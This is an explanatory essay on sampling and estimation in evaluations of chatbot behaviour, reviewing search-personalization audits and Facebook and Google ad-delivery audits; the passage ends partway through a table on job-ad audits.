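# Sampling Prompts, Contexts, Users and Randomness in Evaluations of Language Model Behavior

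## What does an evaluation need to estimate, and what makes chatbot answers vary?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Companies, academics and government institutes test how often these chatbots behave in ways that matter to users, such as making a false medical claim or agreeing with a user who is wrong. They usually send the model a set of prompts, have a grader (a person, a rule or another model) decide whether each answer shows the behavior, and report the share of answers that do.

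That share may be quite different from the rate that users encounter, though readers tend to treat the two as the same. Most evaluators run stateless tests, in which they send each prompt separately through the model's API, the programming interface for developers, with no account, memory or earlier conversation. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, call this offline evaluation and contrast it with field evaluation, in which real users ask the chatbot set questions from their own accounts. The contrast matters because a consumer app adds a good deal of material to a user's message before sending it to the model.

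### The path of a message

Suppose a user types "Can I take ibuprofen every day?" into a chat app. Providers do not publish everything that happens next, but their help pages and outside audits give the outline. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) divide the process into nine layers, from the text box to the formatting of the reply. They could not observe two of these layers at all: the serving machinery and the exact version of the model.

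A user's account helps decide which model answers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, people on the Free and Go plans get a model called GPT-5.6 Luna, while eligible subscribers can choose GPT-6 and set its thinking time. A subscriber who reaches a usage limit may continue with another model, so the ibuprofen question can go to one model in the morning and another in the afternoon. The choice was more automatic when GPT-5 launched in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a router that picked a model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needed and the user's stated intent. OpenAI kept training the router on users' behavior, so its choices could shift from month to month.

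The app then assembles the text that the model will process, starting with the system prompt, a set of instructions from the provider that the user normally does not see. Anthropic's Claude apps put one at the start of every conversation, but updates to it do not apply to the API. Anthropic's *System prompts* includes only one version for each current model, used in some chats with web search turned off. The text can change substantially between releases. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared two successive versions and found a long new passage forbidding the model to reproduce lyrics, along with an instruction to keep answers brief. Anyone who measured lyric copying or answer length only through the API would have tested a system without those instructions.

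Information the product has about the user comes after the system prompt. ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, saved details, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, as OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announces a newer memory system, shows two answers to the same question about flash equipment for underwater photography. The answer without memory is a general checklist that leaves the user to work out what fits, while the answer with memory names one trigger for that user's camera and housing. Information from past conversations can still affect answers when memory is off. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes on earlier conversations that the system keeps for a limited time and uses when it detects a serious risk. The same question about painkillers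 could reach the model with such a note for one user and without one for another.

The model's input also includes earlier turns of the same chat. Evaluators use the term "conversation prefix" for everything up to and including the message awaiting an answer. A question about ibuprofen is, in effect, a different question if the user mentioned kidney disease four turns earlier, even when the wording is the same.

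Filters check the assembled text. In Anthropic's Fable models, automated classifiers run on every request and cover memory, search results and files as well as the latest message, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. If they block a request for biology or cybersecurity reasons, a less capable Opus model may answer instead. Filters may also treat users differently. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists "account trust signals" among the things the company is working into the system. Tools add more variation, because web search results depend on the day and memory can shape the search query.

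The last source of variation is chance. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a procedure called decoding turns these probabilities into text, usually by drawing at random. A setting called temperature controls how widely the draws spread; at zero, the model always picks the most likely token. A model therefore has a distribution of answers to a prompt rather than one answer, which is the starting point of *Beyond One Output* (2026), a study of how researchers cope with this randomness. Wang, Ho and Koyejo repeatedly asked GPT-4o mini, through the API at a temperature of 1, to recommend five companies. Although nothing about the user or the wording changed, Tesla appeared in only 93% of the answers.

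A stateless test keeps the prompt, the random draw and the model, or the nearest version of it that the API offers. It drops memory, custom instructions, earlier turns, the consumer system prompt and the product's choice of model, and it has no tools unless the evaluator adds them. Filters still apply, but differently. Claude's apps switch to the fallback model by default, whereas a developer must set this up, so an API test can record a refusal where an app user would have received an answer from Opus. Evaluators have begun to measure the combined effect (Wang, Baumann and colleagues found that accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average), but measuring an evaluation's error requires first defining the quantity it should estimate.

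### The target, written down

A study's estimand is the quantity it sets out to estimate. Many benchmark scores have a narrow estimand. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for measuring enterprise AI systems, defines its estimand as the performance of one fully specified system on a fixed bank of questions, and explicitly makes no claim about the tasks businesses have in the world. That performance is worth measuring, but it doesn't answer the question about users.

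For a deployed chatbot, the natural estimand is an average over the occasions on which somebody is waiting for an answer. Let $u$ stand for the user (with the plan, settings and memory that belong to the account), $c$ for the conversation prefix, $t$ for the time and $r$ for the random draws. Let $Y(u,c,t,r)$ equal 1 if the grader finds the behavior in the resulting answer and 0 if not. Then

$$\theta \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{(u,c,t)\sim P}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\,Y(u,c,t,r)\,\big]\Big] \;=\; \sum_i w_i\,p_i .$$

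The inner average is over random draws of the answer to the same message. It gives $p_i$, the chance that the answer on occasion $i$ shows the behavior. The outer average is over users, prefixes and times, in the proportions set by the target population $P$. In the sum on the right, the weight $w_i$ is occasion $i$'s share of the total, and the weights add up to one.

Time belongs in the formula because providers change models, prompts and memory without the user doing anything. The choice of $P$ needs as much care. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) points out that the same test run can support two scores, one for the tasks that happened to be in the benchmark and one, after reweighting, for a stated population of tasks, and that the two can rank systems differently.

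The right target also depends on whether an evaluation is describing current use or comparing models. The average of $Y$ over today's logs describes each model's outcomes with its current users. For comparing models, *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) defines the target as the average outcome if the whole target population used a given model. If people with harder questions tend to pick the stronger model, its logs may look worse than a weaker model's, so only the second target makes the comparison fair.

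### How often does it happen?

This question has several correct answers even after the population is defined. For example, a chatbot might have 100 users, with most using it a little and a few using it constantly.

| | Light users | Heavy users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Messages per user | 10 | 310 | |
| Messages in all | 900 | 3,100 | 4,000 |
| Chance of the behavior per answer | 1% | 5% | |
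| Expected answers showing it | 9 | 155 | 164 |

The per-message rate is 164 out of 4,000, or 4.1%. Every message counts equally, so the ten heavy users supply more than three quarters of the weight. The per-user rate is the average of each person's rate, or $(90 \times 1\% + 10 \times 5\%)/100 = 1.4\%$. Both fit the formula above with different weights. With $N$ messages and $U$ users, the per-message rate uses $w_i = 1/N$ and the per-user rate uses $w_i = 1/(U n_u)$, where $n_u$ is the number of messages from the user who sent message $i$.

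The ever-exposed rate is the share of users who see the behavior at least once. If answers fail independently, a light user's chance of seeing it is $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 9.6%, and a heavy user's is practically 100%. Roughly 8.6 light users and all 10 heavy users are therefore exposed, or about 18.6% of users.

Unlike the other two figures, the ever-exposed rate grows with time. If the table describes one week and habits stay the same, more than 99% of users will have met the behavior within a year, while the per-message and per-user rates will not have changed. The ever-exposed rate also depends on how failures cluster. The same 164 bad answers could all fall on one light user and one heavy user, which would leave the first two rates unchanged but lower the ever-exposed rate to 2%. Estimating it therefore requires following whole users over a stated period, and even a large sample of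 single messages is not enough.

Published figures differ by unit in this way. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, the figures were 0.15% and 0.03%. These figures count what users write, not how the model replies, but the arithmetic is the same. OpenAI puts ChatGPT's audience at a billion people a week, so 0.07% of users is 700,000 people. OpenAI also estimated rates for suicide, 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, but these differ in definition as well as unit. The user figure counts explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure counts explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Anthropic used a third unit, the session, when it reported that the safeguards on Claude Fable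 5 trigger in less than 5% of sessions. Readers can't convert that into a rate per user or per message without knowing how many messages a session holds.

### Samples, weights and two kinds of error

No evaluator can grade every answer, so evaluators use a sample to represent the population. The sampling frame is the list or source from which they draw the sample, such as a log of conversations, a panel of volunteers or a file of benchmark questions. People missing from the frame cannot appear in the sample. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) treats a dataset called PRISM as the traffic of a deployed chatbot. The population is then 68,371 rated responses from 1,500 participants, and extending the result to anyone else requires a separate argument. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar point about Chatbot Arena,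 a site where visitors compare two models' answers. Its prompts come from real people, but from the kind of people who visit the site.

Weights correct for a sample whose proportions differ from the population's. Suppose an evaluator of the chatbot in the table grades the answers to 500 messages from light users and 500 from heavy users. On average, 5 answers to light users and 25 to heavy users will show the behavior. The raw rate is therefore 3%, which matches none of the rates worked out above. Weighting the two groups by their share of messages (22.5% and 77.5%) gives 4.1%, and weighting them by their share of users (90% and 10%) gives 1.4%. An evaluator who knows the shares can calculate both rates from the same 1,000 graded answers. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) gives the general rule, which is to average within each group and then weight each group by its size in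 the population, no matter how many of the labels it received.

The unweighted 3% reflects bias, an error that repeating the study does not average out. A million messages split evenly between the groups would still give 3%. Variance is how much results differ between repetitions because of which users, prompts and random draws were sampled, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Large automated tests are risky because they drive variance close to zero, which gives a biased estimate a very narrow margin of error.

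### Prevalence, comparison and the worst case

How to draw the sample depends on what the evaluator wants to know. To estimate prevalence, the rate of a behavior in the population, the evaluator should use a sample that resembles real use or is weighted to match it. If the behavior is rare, the evaluator will have to grade many answers to find a few that show it.

Comparing groups of users requires enough people in each group, including the small ones. Wang, Ho and Koyejo recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States and drew them evenly from Black women, Black men, White women and White men. A proportional sample of the same size would have included far fewer Black participants and made the comparison much less precise. However, a simple average over the 400 users of either chatbot does not describe its actual user base, because American users do not divide into four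 equal groups of this kind and many belong to none of them. An evaluator must also decide whether to give every group the same prompts. If each group asks its own questions, a difference in the results may come from the questions.

An evaluator searching for the worst case can ignore proportions, because a single input that makes the system fail proves that the failure is possible. The share of attempts that produce a failure mostly reflects how hard the evaluator looked. OpenAI selected the conversations in its mental health tests because they were likely to draw out bad responses, and it warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic", meaning the conversations that real users have with the product. On that hard set, an update to GPT-5 raised the share of acceptable answers from 27% to 92%, which cut failures by about 89%. OpenAI estimated that the same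 update cut failures by 65% in challenging mental health conversations from real traffic.

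## How did search-engine audits tell personalization apart from noise?

Researchers began asking whether Google Search treated its users differently about a decade before ChatGPT. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the activist Eli Pariser warned that algorithms might come to show people only what they were expected to want. *What did you see?* (2018), a paper on filter bubbles, recounts that Pariser's evidence included screenshots from two friends who had searched Google for "Egypt" and received very different results.

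The screenshots show that the results differed, but not why. Google may have personalized them based on who was searching or what that person had done before. It may also have updated its index between the two searches, or answered them from different data centers. One pair of screenshots can't show whether personalization was the cause, because nobody knows how much the results would have differed if the same person had searched twice.

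*Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2013) presented a way to measure personalization separately from noise, and later search-engine audits built on it.

### The controls and the noise floor

To test for personalization, researchers create several Google accounts that differ in one feature, such as the owner's stated gender, run the same searches from each account, and compare the results. But identical searches can return different results for reasons unrelated to that feature. Hannak and colleagues listed these reasons and found a control for each.

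| Why identical searches can differ | Control |
|---|---|
| Google updates its index all the time | All accounts run the same search at the same moment |
| Data centers hold slightly different copies of the index | All searches go to one fixed Google address |
| Google infers a user's location from the internet (IP) address | All searches leave from one subnet, a block of neighboring addresses |
| One search influences the next | The accounts wait 11 minutes between searches |
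| The search API can return different results from the website | The accounts use the ordinary web page |
| Google runs A/B tests, which show altered results to some users | A twin control measures the difference that remains |

The 11-minute wait came from a separate experiment. Hannak and colleagues noticed that someone who searched for "hawaii" and then for "urban outfitters", a clothing chain, got results about the chain in Hawaii. They called this the carry-over effect. To find out how long it lasted, they searched for "test" in one browser, waited, and then searched for "touring". In a second browser they searched only for "touring". When the wait was less than ten minutes, the two "touring" pages shared about seven results out of ten, and the first browser's page included links about Turing tests. With a longer wait the effect disappeared. Other pairs of searches gave much the same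 results, as did browsers with no Google account.

The last control in the table, the twin control, measures noise from causes that the researchers could not remove. A twin is a second account set up identically to one already in the experiment, and it runs the same searches at the same time. Nothing about the user differs between the twins, so any difference in their results must be noise. Hannak and colleagues call the size of that difference the noise floor and count only differences larger than this as personalization.

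This gives a simple estimator. Let $d(a,b)$ be the share of positions at which two result pages differ. If $u$ is the page a user receives, and $c$ and $c'$ are the pages two identical control accounts receive for the same search, then the estimated effect of personalization is

$$\Delta \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[d(u,c)\big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}\big[d(c,c')\big].$$

The first term contains personalization and noise together, and the second contains noise alone.

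### Real users and invented ones

Hannak and colleagues first applied the estimator to real people. Through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, they recruited 200 Americans who were logged in to Google accounts and paid each $2. The participants sent their browsing through a proxy, a relay server the researchers controlled, and opened a web page that ran 80 searches automatically. Whenever the proxy received a search, it ran the same search at the same time from two fresh Google accounts, which gave the researchers two comparison pages for every page a participant received.

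On average, results differed between a user and a control 11.7 percentage points more often than between two controls. The top positions on the page changed least. Searches for companies and political topics, such as "gap", "home depot" and "human rights", were among the most personalized, and factual questions such as "what is gout" were among the least. In an extended version of *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) repeated the test with 100 Bing users and found a difference of 15.8 points.

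To find the cause, the researchers used artificial accounts whose entire history they knew. These accounts ran 120 searches a day for a week. Searching from a different state typically changed one result per page. Logging in changed the order of the results but not which results appeared. The browser, the operating system and the owner's stated age and gender had no measurable effect.

The researchers also invented histories for the accounts. They used data on which websites appeal to which groups, and had each account behave like a member of one group, such as people earning more than $150,000 a year. Some accounts ran 100 searches a day for sites that their group favored. Others also clicked on the results, or browsed pages on 50 such sites every day. None of these histories changed the results by more than the noise floor. In the extended version, Hannák and colleagues ran the tests for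 30 days and added a much cruder signal by having an account search for news 24 times a day and always click on the same outlet, such as Fox News. The outlet still did not rise in that account's results.

Location explains much of why real users received personalized results while accounts with invented histories did not. Hannák and colleagues read through the most personalized results and found that most of the personalization on Google was geographic. Real users saw branches of stores in other parts of the country, even though the proxy made all their searches appear to come from a single address. Google evidently had other information about where these people lived, which the invented accounts had never given it.

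Google may still have used its users' histories, but needed a longer history than the artificial accounts had, or a different kind. A month of scripted searching is short compared with years of real use, and 84% of the participants also used Gmail. The researchers suggested that history might matter only for the few minutes that carry-over lasts, and they wrote that they "cannot claim the absence of personalization". A null result from artificial accounts applies only to the features built into them, and the same limit applies to simulated chatbot users. The comparison with real users captures the combined effect of everything that sets a real account apart from a fresh one, but it can't isolate which difference is responsible.

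### Where the controls failed

A noise floor covers only the noise that affects both controls. Anything that affects the user but not the controls is counted as personalization, as happened with the proxy. Google refused encrypted searches that came through a proxy, so the participants' searches were unencrypted while the controls' were encrypted. Google's unencrypted pages carried a notice that some types of personalization were switched off. Hannak and colleagues therefore call the 11.7-point estimate a lower bound.

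That description is less certain than it sounds, because the connection also created differences. In a pilot test for the extended version, Hannák and colleagues compared browsers with no history. They measured overlap as the number of results two pages share divided by the number of distinct results on both. Two encrypted browsers had an average overlap of 0.998, while an encrypted and an unencrypted one had 0.95. On pages of ten links, 0.95 means that about a quarter of one link differs on average. The researchers judged this acceptable because noise caused more variation than the missing encryption did. Their figures support this for the order of the results but not for which results appeared. The proxy therefore hid some personalization and added some false personalization, and we can't tell from the study which effect was larger.

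Hannak and colleagues also found that 9 of the 22 machines they had rented in Amazon's Virginia data center were receiving results full of British links. Google's database apparently placed those machines' IP addresses in Britain. If a test account had run on one of the nine and its control on one of the others, the error would have looked like strong personalization. If two twin accounts had been split the same way, it would have raised the noise floor and hidden real effects. The researchers confirmed that the British links did not depend on the account and stopped using the nine machines.

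The choice of searches also limits the result. Of the 120 searches on the list, 110 came from Google's annual record of popular searches and 10 from popular topics on WebMD, a health website. Each participant ran 50 searches from this list and 30 others that the researchers picked. Popular searches are worth studying because they affect many people, but averaging over them equally doesn't give the average for all the searches people make. The two averages could differ greatly, since in the tests with artificial accounts, 82% of "what is" searches returned identical results, compared with 43% of searches for gadgets. A list with more gadgets would have produced a higher figure for personalization from the same search engine.

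### The noise floor moves

Location had the clearest effect in the first study, so several of the same researchers examined it more closely. In *Location, Location, Location*, Kliman-Silver, Hannak and colleagues (2015) fed false GPS coordinates to the mobile version of Google Search to simulate searches from 59 places: 22 states, 22 counties in Ohio and 15 voting districts around Cleveland. The 240 search terms included local services such as "hospital", controversial topics such as "gay marriage", and the names of politicians. To check that Google used the coordinates to determine location, the researchers sent the same ones from 50 machines around the country, and 94% of the results matched.

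A later study measured noise by sending every search twice from each location. The paired results differed far more than in the earlier study, especially for local searches. Two identical requests for "school", sent at the same moment from the same coordinates, often returned substantially different pages. Embedded maps caused about a quarter of this noise, usually because one page had a map and the other did not. Results for brand names such as "Starbucks" varied less.

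After subtracting the noise, Kliman-Silver and colleagues found that 18% to 34% of the results for local searches varied with location, and that the differences grew with distance. For politicians and controversial topics, results differed barely more between places than between identical searches run at the same time from the same place. Using the low noise floor from the 2013 study would have overstated the effect of location on local searches. Pooling all 240 terms into a single noise floor would have set it too high for politicians and too low for hospitals. Auditors therefore have to measure noise on the same searches, and at the same time, as the effect they are correcting.

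### Audits without a twin

*Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages* (Robertson, Lazer and Wilson, 2018) moved the audit into users' own browsers, which avoids the proxy. In the weeks after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, 187 people installed a Chrome extension that ran political searches in an ordinary window and an incognito window at the same time. An incognito window does not use the browser's existing cookies, the small files that websites use to recognize a visitor. The study collected 15,337 pairs of pages and scored how much the pages in each pair differed, giving more weight to the top of the page. Scores were 19.3% higher for people who were logged in to Google than for people who were not.

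Both windows shared a computer, a connection and a location. This made the comparison close, but it also cancelled any effect of location, the main source of personalization in the earlier work. The design relied on incognito mode to remove other personalization, though the researchers acknowledged that Google's description of the mode is unclear. They also did not wait between searches, arguing that carry-over should affect both windows equally.

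The larger gap is that nobody opened two incognito windows side by side, so the study has no noise floor and each score contains an unknown amount of noise. Comparing logged-in and logged-out users helps, since noise should affect both groups, but noise still distorts the percentage difference between them. Suppose the two groups scored 12 and 10, and noise supplied 5 points of each. The raw scores differ by 20%, but the personalization behind them (7 points against 5) differs by 40%.

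*Measuring the "Filter Bubble"*, a study by DuckDuckGo, could not separate personalization from noise because it did not pair each search with an identical one run at the same time. DuckDuckGo is a search engine that competes with Google and advertises that it does not track its users. For the study, 87 American volunteers searched Google for "gun control", "immigration" and "vaccinations" at 9 p.m. Eastern time on June 24, 2018, first logged out and in private browsing mode, then in normal mode. Among the 76 who used desktop computers, between 57% and 92% saw a private-mode page that nobody else saw, depending on the search. DuckDuckGo concluded that Google tailors results even to people who try to be anonymous.

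The share of unique pages is a poor measure of personalization, because a single changed link makes a page unique. If each of ten links had a 5% chance of changing for reasons unrelated to personalization, about 40% of pages would differ from the usual one. DuckDuckGo argued that most people would still see the same page during A/B tests, but it had no pairs of identical requests to show how much results varied that evening without personalization.

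DuckDuckGo's better evidence compares differences within and between people. For "gun control", a volunteer's private and normal pages differed by 1.03 changes on average, while the private pages of two random volunteers differed by 2.89. Chance alone would make one person's two pages differ as much as two strangers' pages, so something stable separated the volunteers. It may have been personalization, but each volunteer's two searches also shared a place, a device and probably a data center. To account for location, DuckDuckGo replaced links to local websites with a placeholder. Location may have mattered little anyway, since Kliman-Silver and colleagues found that results for controversial topics hardly changed from place to place. However, they sent all their searches to one data center, unlike DuckDuckGo's volunteers. An unused computer on each volunteer's home connection, searching at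 the same moment, would have largely separated the effect of the person from the effects of location and network route.

Google rejected DuckDuckGo's conclusion. Search Engine Land's *DuckDuckGo study says Google search personalization perpetuating ‘filter bubble’* quotes Danny Sullivan, who spoke for Google's search team, as saying that results can differ "but usually for non-personalized reasons", such as location, language, platform and time. The dispute is partly about definitions, because Hannak and colleagues count location as personalization and Google does not. Most of the personalization they found on Google would not count under Google's definition. DuckDuckGo's data cannot settle the rest of the dispute.

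### Results shown and results chosen

All of these audits gave everyone the same searches, or nearly the same. That is the right way to isolate personalization, but people don't all search for the same things. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature* in 2023) recorded what people saw when they chose their own searches. Volunteers installed a browser extension that saved their Google results around the American elections of 2018 and 2020. The researchers collected 105,327 result pages from 276 people in the first wave and 227,659 pages from 459 people in the second.

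The researchers scored news websites from −1 (only Democrats shared the site on Twitter) to 1 (only Republicans did) and compared the average strong Republican with the average strong Democrat.

| Gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News sites shown in Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News sites opened from Google results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All news sites visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

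The gap in what Google showed people was small. In 2020 it was slightly more than the distance between *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times* on the same scale. Differences in people's search terms largely explained it. The gap was wider in what people chose to open, and widest in everything they read. Robertson and colleagues concluded that users' own choices, more than Google's algorithm, drive exposure to partisan news. Their volunteers had opted in and used desktop computers. The study had no twins, so the researchers separated the effect of the search terms by statistical adjustment rather than by experiment.

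The effect of personalization is therefore different from the rate that users encounter (the $\theta$ of the previous section). The effect compares different users who ask the same thing, while the rate also depends on what each user asks. Two groups that ask different questions can get very different answers even from a system with no personalization. Chatbot users also choose their questions, although they usually get one answer instead of ten links to pick from.

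### From ranked links to random text

This method suits search results because two identical searches mostly agree. With random decoding, a chatbot seldom gives the same text twice for the same request, so an audit that compared exact wording could not tell personalization from noise. The evaluator therefore has to compare something coarser, such as the grader's verdict or the product that the answer recommends. Even then the noise can be high. In a test by Wang, Ho and Koyejo, Tesla appeared in 93% of answers to one repeated prompt, so two answers would differ on whether they mention Tesla 13% of the time ($2 \times 0.93 \times 0.07$).

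Suppose an evaluator asks the same set of questions through users' accounts and through pairs of identical fresh accounts, which serve as controls. A grader's verdicts differ between the two controls on 30% of questions, and between a user's account and a control on 38%. Because 30 points of disagreement appear even between identical accounts, 8 points are left for personalization. Without the paired controls, the evaluator might attribute all 38 points to it. With 100 independent pairs of each kind, the standard error of the difference is about 6.7 points, so chance alone could easily produce an 8-point gap. With 1,000 pairs of each kind, the standard error falls to 2.1 points.

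The 8 points measure neither the share of answers that personalization changed nor the change in the rate of the behavior. A single question with a yes-or-no verdict illustrates what they do mean. If the control accounts' answers show the behavior with probability $q$, twins disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$. The first column of numbers below gives rates that fit the example, and the second describes a user whose memory removes the behavior entirely.

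| | Memory raises the rate | Memory removes the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Rate in control accounts | 18.4% | 40% |
| Rate in the user's account | 31.0% | 0% |
| Two control answers disagree | 30% | 48% |
| A user's and a control's answer disagree | 38% | 40% |
| Two answers to the same user disagree | 42.8% | 0% |
| Excess over the controls' noise floor | 8 points | −8 points |
| Excess over the average of both noise floors | 1.6 points | 16 points |

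When memory removes the behavior, the search-audit estimator gives a negative number, although personalization has had a large effect. The estimator assumes that a user's results are about as noisy as a control's. That was reasonable for ranked links, but memory can make a chatbot's answers to one person much steadier, or much more variable, than its answers to a stranger. The remedy is to ask the user's own account the same question repeatedly as well, and to compare the disagreement between accounts with the average disagreement within them. If the answers fall into categories $k$, with probabilities $p_k$ for the user and $q_k$ for the control, then

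$$D_{\text{between}}-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(D_{\text{user}}+D_{\text{control}}\big)\;=\;\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k-q_k)^2 .$$

The right-hand side is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. For a yes-or-no verdict, it equals the square of the difference between the two rates, so a change of 12.6 points appears as only 1.6 points and a change of 40 points as 16.

An evaluator who wants to know how memory changes the rate of one behavior can subtract the rate without memory from the rate with it. Comparing whole distributions is worth the extra work when answers take many forms or when personalization pushes users in opposite directions. If memory raises the rate by 10 points for half the users and lowers it by 10 for the other half, the average rate stays the same. The squared differences do not cancel, so the comparison still detects the effect.

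Some of the older controls transfer easily to chatbots. An evaluator can send messages from the user's account and the control account at the same time and from the same place. But an evaluator can't pin a chatbot to one server or one exact version of the model, so the twins have to capture that variation, which they can do only if they are on the same plan as the user. Comparing a subscriber with a free control account would repeat the mistake made with the proxy, because the two accounts may not reach the same model.

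Carry-over is harder to prevent than it was in 2012. A new chat removes the earlier turns but not the stored memory, which does not expire after ten minutes. The answer to the fiftieth test question on an account may therefore be influenced by the previous 49. An evaluator can switch memory off, but that removes part of what the test should measure. If the product allows it, restoring the account to its starting state after each question avoids the problem. Otherwise, asking the questions in a different random order on each account at least prevents carry-over from always affecting the same questions.

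## Why did ad-delivery audits find it hard to say what caused a difference?

Search auditors chose who was asking and observed the results. Most ad-delivery auditors instead buy an ad, keep its text, image and budget fixed, and observe which people the platform shows it to. They can't choose those people, because the platform's choice is what they want to measure. Suppose an ad for lumberjack jobs reaches mostly men. The auditor would see the same totals whether the platform predicted that men would click on it, other advertisers outbid the auditor for women, or more men were online that day.

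### How an ad finds its audience

An advertiser on Facebook supplies the ad, describes a target audience (the people eligible to see it), picks an objective such as views or clicks, and sets a budget. Whenever an eligible user opens a page with room for an ad, Facebook holds an auction among all the ads aimed at that user and usually bids on each advertiser's behalf.

*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) reports that Facebook's ad auctions combine each bid with an estimate of how likely people are to act on the ad and a score for its quality and relevance to the user. A relevant ad can therefore beat a higher bid. Platforms also spread an advertiser's spending over time and avoid showing one user the same advertiser too often. The advertiser receives totals, such as how many men and women saw the ad, but is not told which people saw it or why it lost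 other auctions.

### Gaps without a known cause

Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, worked from the user's side, as the search auditors had. Their program opened 1,000 fresh browsers as simulated users and randomly set half to female and half to male on Google's Ad Settings page. Each browser then visited 100 popular employment websites and collected the ads that Google placed on the *Times of India* site. Ads for a coaching service that promised executive jobs paying more than $200,000 appeared 1,852 times for the male group and 318 times for the female group.

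The simulated users were not independent, because they all drew on the same pool of ads and the same advertisers' budgets. Datta and colleagues therefore ran the browsers in blocks of ten and used a test that does not assume independence. They trained a classifier to predict a browser's gender setting from its ads, and it was right for 93% of the browsers left out of its training. They then shuffled the gender labels within each block a million times to estimate how often chance alone would produce such accuracy, and found that it almost never would.

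The gender setting therefore very probably changed the ads, but Datta and colleagues could not tell how. The coaching service may have targeted men, Google's system may have favored them, or other advertisers may have paid more to reach women. The effect was also unstable, as only one of their five gender experiments gave a significant result. When they repeated that experiment's set-up two months later, the coaching ads appeared 48 times, all to male browsers, which was too few to establish a difference.

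Lambrecht and Tucker studied real users instead. They ran Facebook ads for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, with targeting meant to be gender-neutral. As Ali and colleagues recount, the ads reached more men than women, even though Facebook had more female users and women clicked on the ads at a higher rate. Lambrecht and Tucker suggested that advertisers had to pay more to reach women, so their ads lost more of the auctions for women. If so, an ad could reach mostly men without Facebook judging that it suited men better.

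### Ruling out explanations one at a time

Ali and colleagues tested this idea by running identical ads with daily budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 dollars. The audiences were over 55% men at the lowest budgets and under 45% men at the highest. The content and targeting were the same, so neither could explain the shift. The pattern fits the theory that women cost more to reach, although the researchers did not observe the prices.

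The result also meant that two ads could be compared fairly only if they had the same budget. In later experiments, Ali and colleagues gave the ads equal budgets and ran them at the same time, so that both faced the same competitors and the same people online. The audience for a bodybuilding ad was still over 75% men on average, while the audience for a cosmetics ad was over 90% women. Budget, timing and targeting could not explain this gap, which left the ads' content as the explanation. When the two ads contained only a link, their audiences were 48% and 40% men. Restoring the text and headline made little difference, but restoring the image brought back the large gap.

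Facebook's system might have learned to send the bodybuilding ad to more men if men clicked on it more in its first few minutes. However, the gap was there from the start. The researchers also swapped the two ads' images after six and a half hours, and within an hour the proportions of men and women who were shown each ad had reversed. The rates at which men and women clicked had not changed significantly.

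To rule out viewers' reactions more firmly, the researchers used images that people could not see. They took five pictures of stereotypical interest to men and five of stereotypical interest to women, and made copies that were 98% transparent. Users saw a white square, but the file still contained the picture. Among all American users, the audience was about 58% men for the first set and about 44% men for the second, and the transparent copies reached much the same audiences as the visible originals. People can't respond differently to identical white squares, so Facebook's software must have classified the images and chosen the audience accordingly. The software could still have relied on predictions built from how men and women responded to earlier ads.

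Facebook reports viewers' gender but not their race, so Ali and colleagues inferred race from location. They used North Carolina's public voter records, which include race, to give Facebook a list of white voters from around Raleigh and Wilmington and Black voters from around Charlotte, Greensboro and other areas. They counted anyone who saw the ad in Raleigh as white.

On its own, this list can't separate race from region. If people in Charlotte liked luxury apartments, that would look like a preference among Black users. For their housing ads, the researchers therefore added a second list, with Black voters from around Raleigh and white voters from around Charlotte. Running every ad on both lists cancels out regional tastes. The estimated share of white viewers still ranged from 27% for luxury rentals to 49% for cheap houses for sale.

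The best-known results come from ads for eleven kinds of job. The lumber ads reached over 90% men and over 70% white users, while the janitor ads reached over 65% women and over 75% Black users. These ads used a single list without a mirrored version, so by the researchers' reasoning, regional tastes could explain part of the racial gap. The gender gap does not have this weakness, because Facebook reported gender directly.

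About 10% of delivery went to people outside the chosen regions, whose race Ali and colleagues could not infer. This share was similar for every ad, and they treated it as noise that affected all ads equally. But the racial mix of these viewers could still have differed between ads. Some voters had presumably also moved between the two sets of regions, and the researchers would have counted them under the wrong race.

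### Separating qualifications from gender

Even a gap that comes from Facebook's own system may have a lawful explanation. American law forbids job advertisers to prefer people by gender or race, but it allows preferences based on qualifications that the job requires. Facebook could argue that its system sent the lumber ads to men because more of the men in the audience were qualified. (Whether this law covers ad platforms at all is unsettled.)

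In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) addressed this defense by advertising similar jobs at companies, or in industries, that employ different proportions of women.

| Job | More men in the workforce | More women in the workforce |
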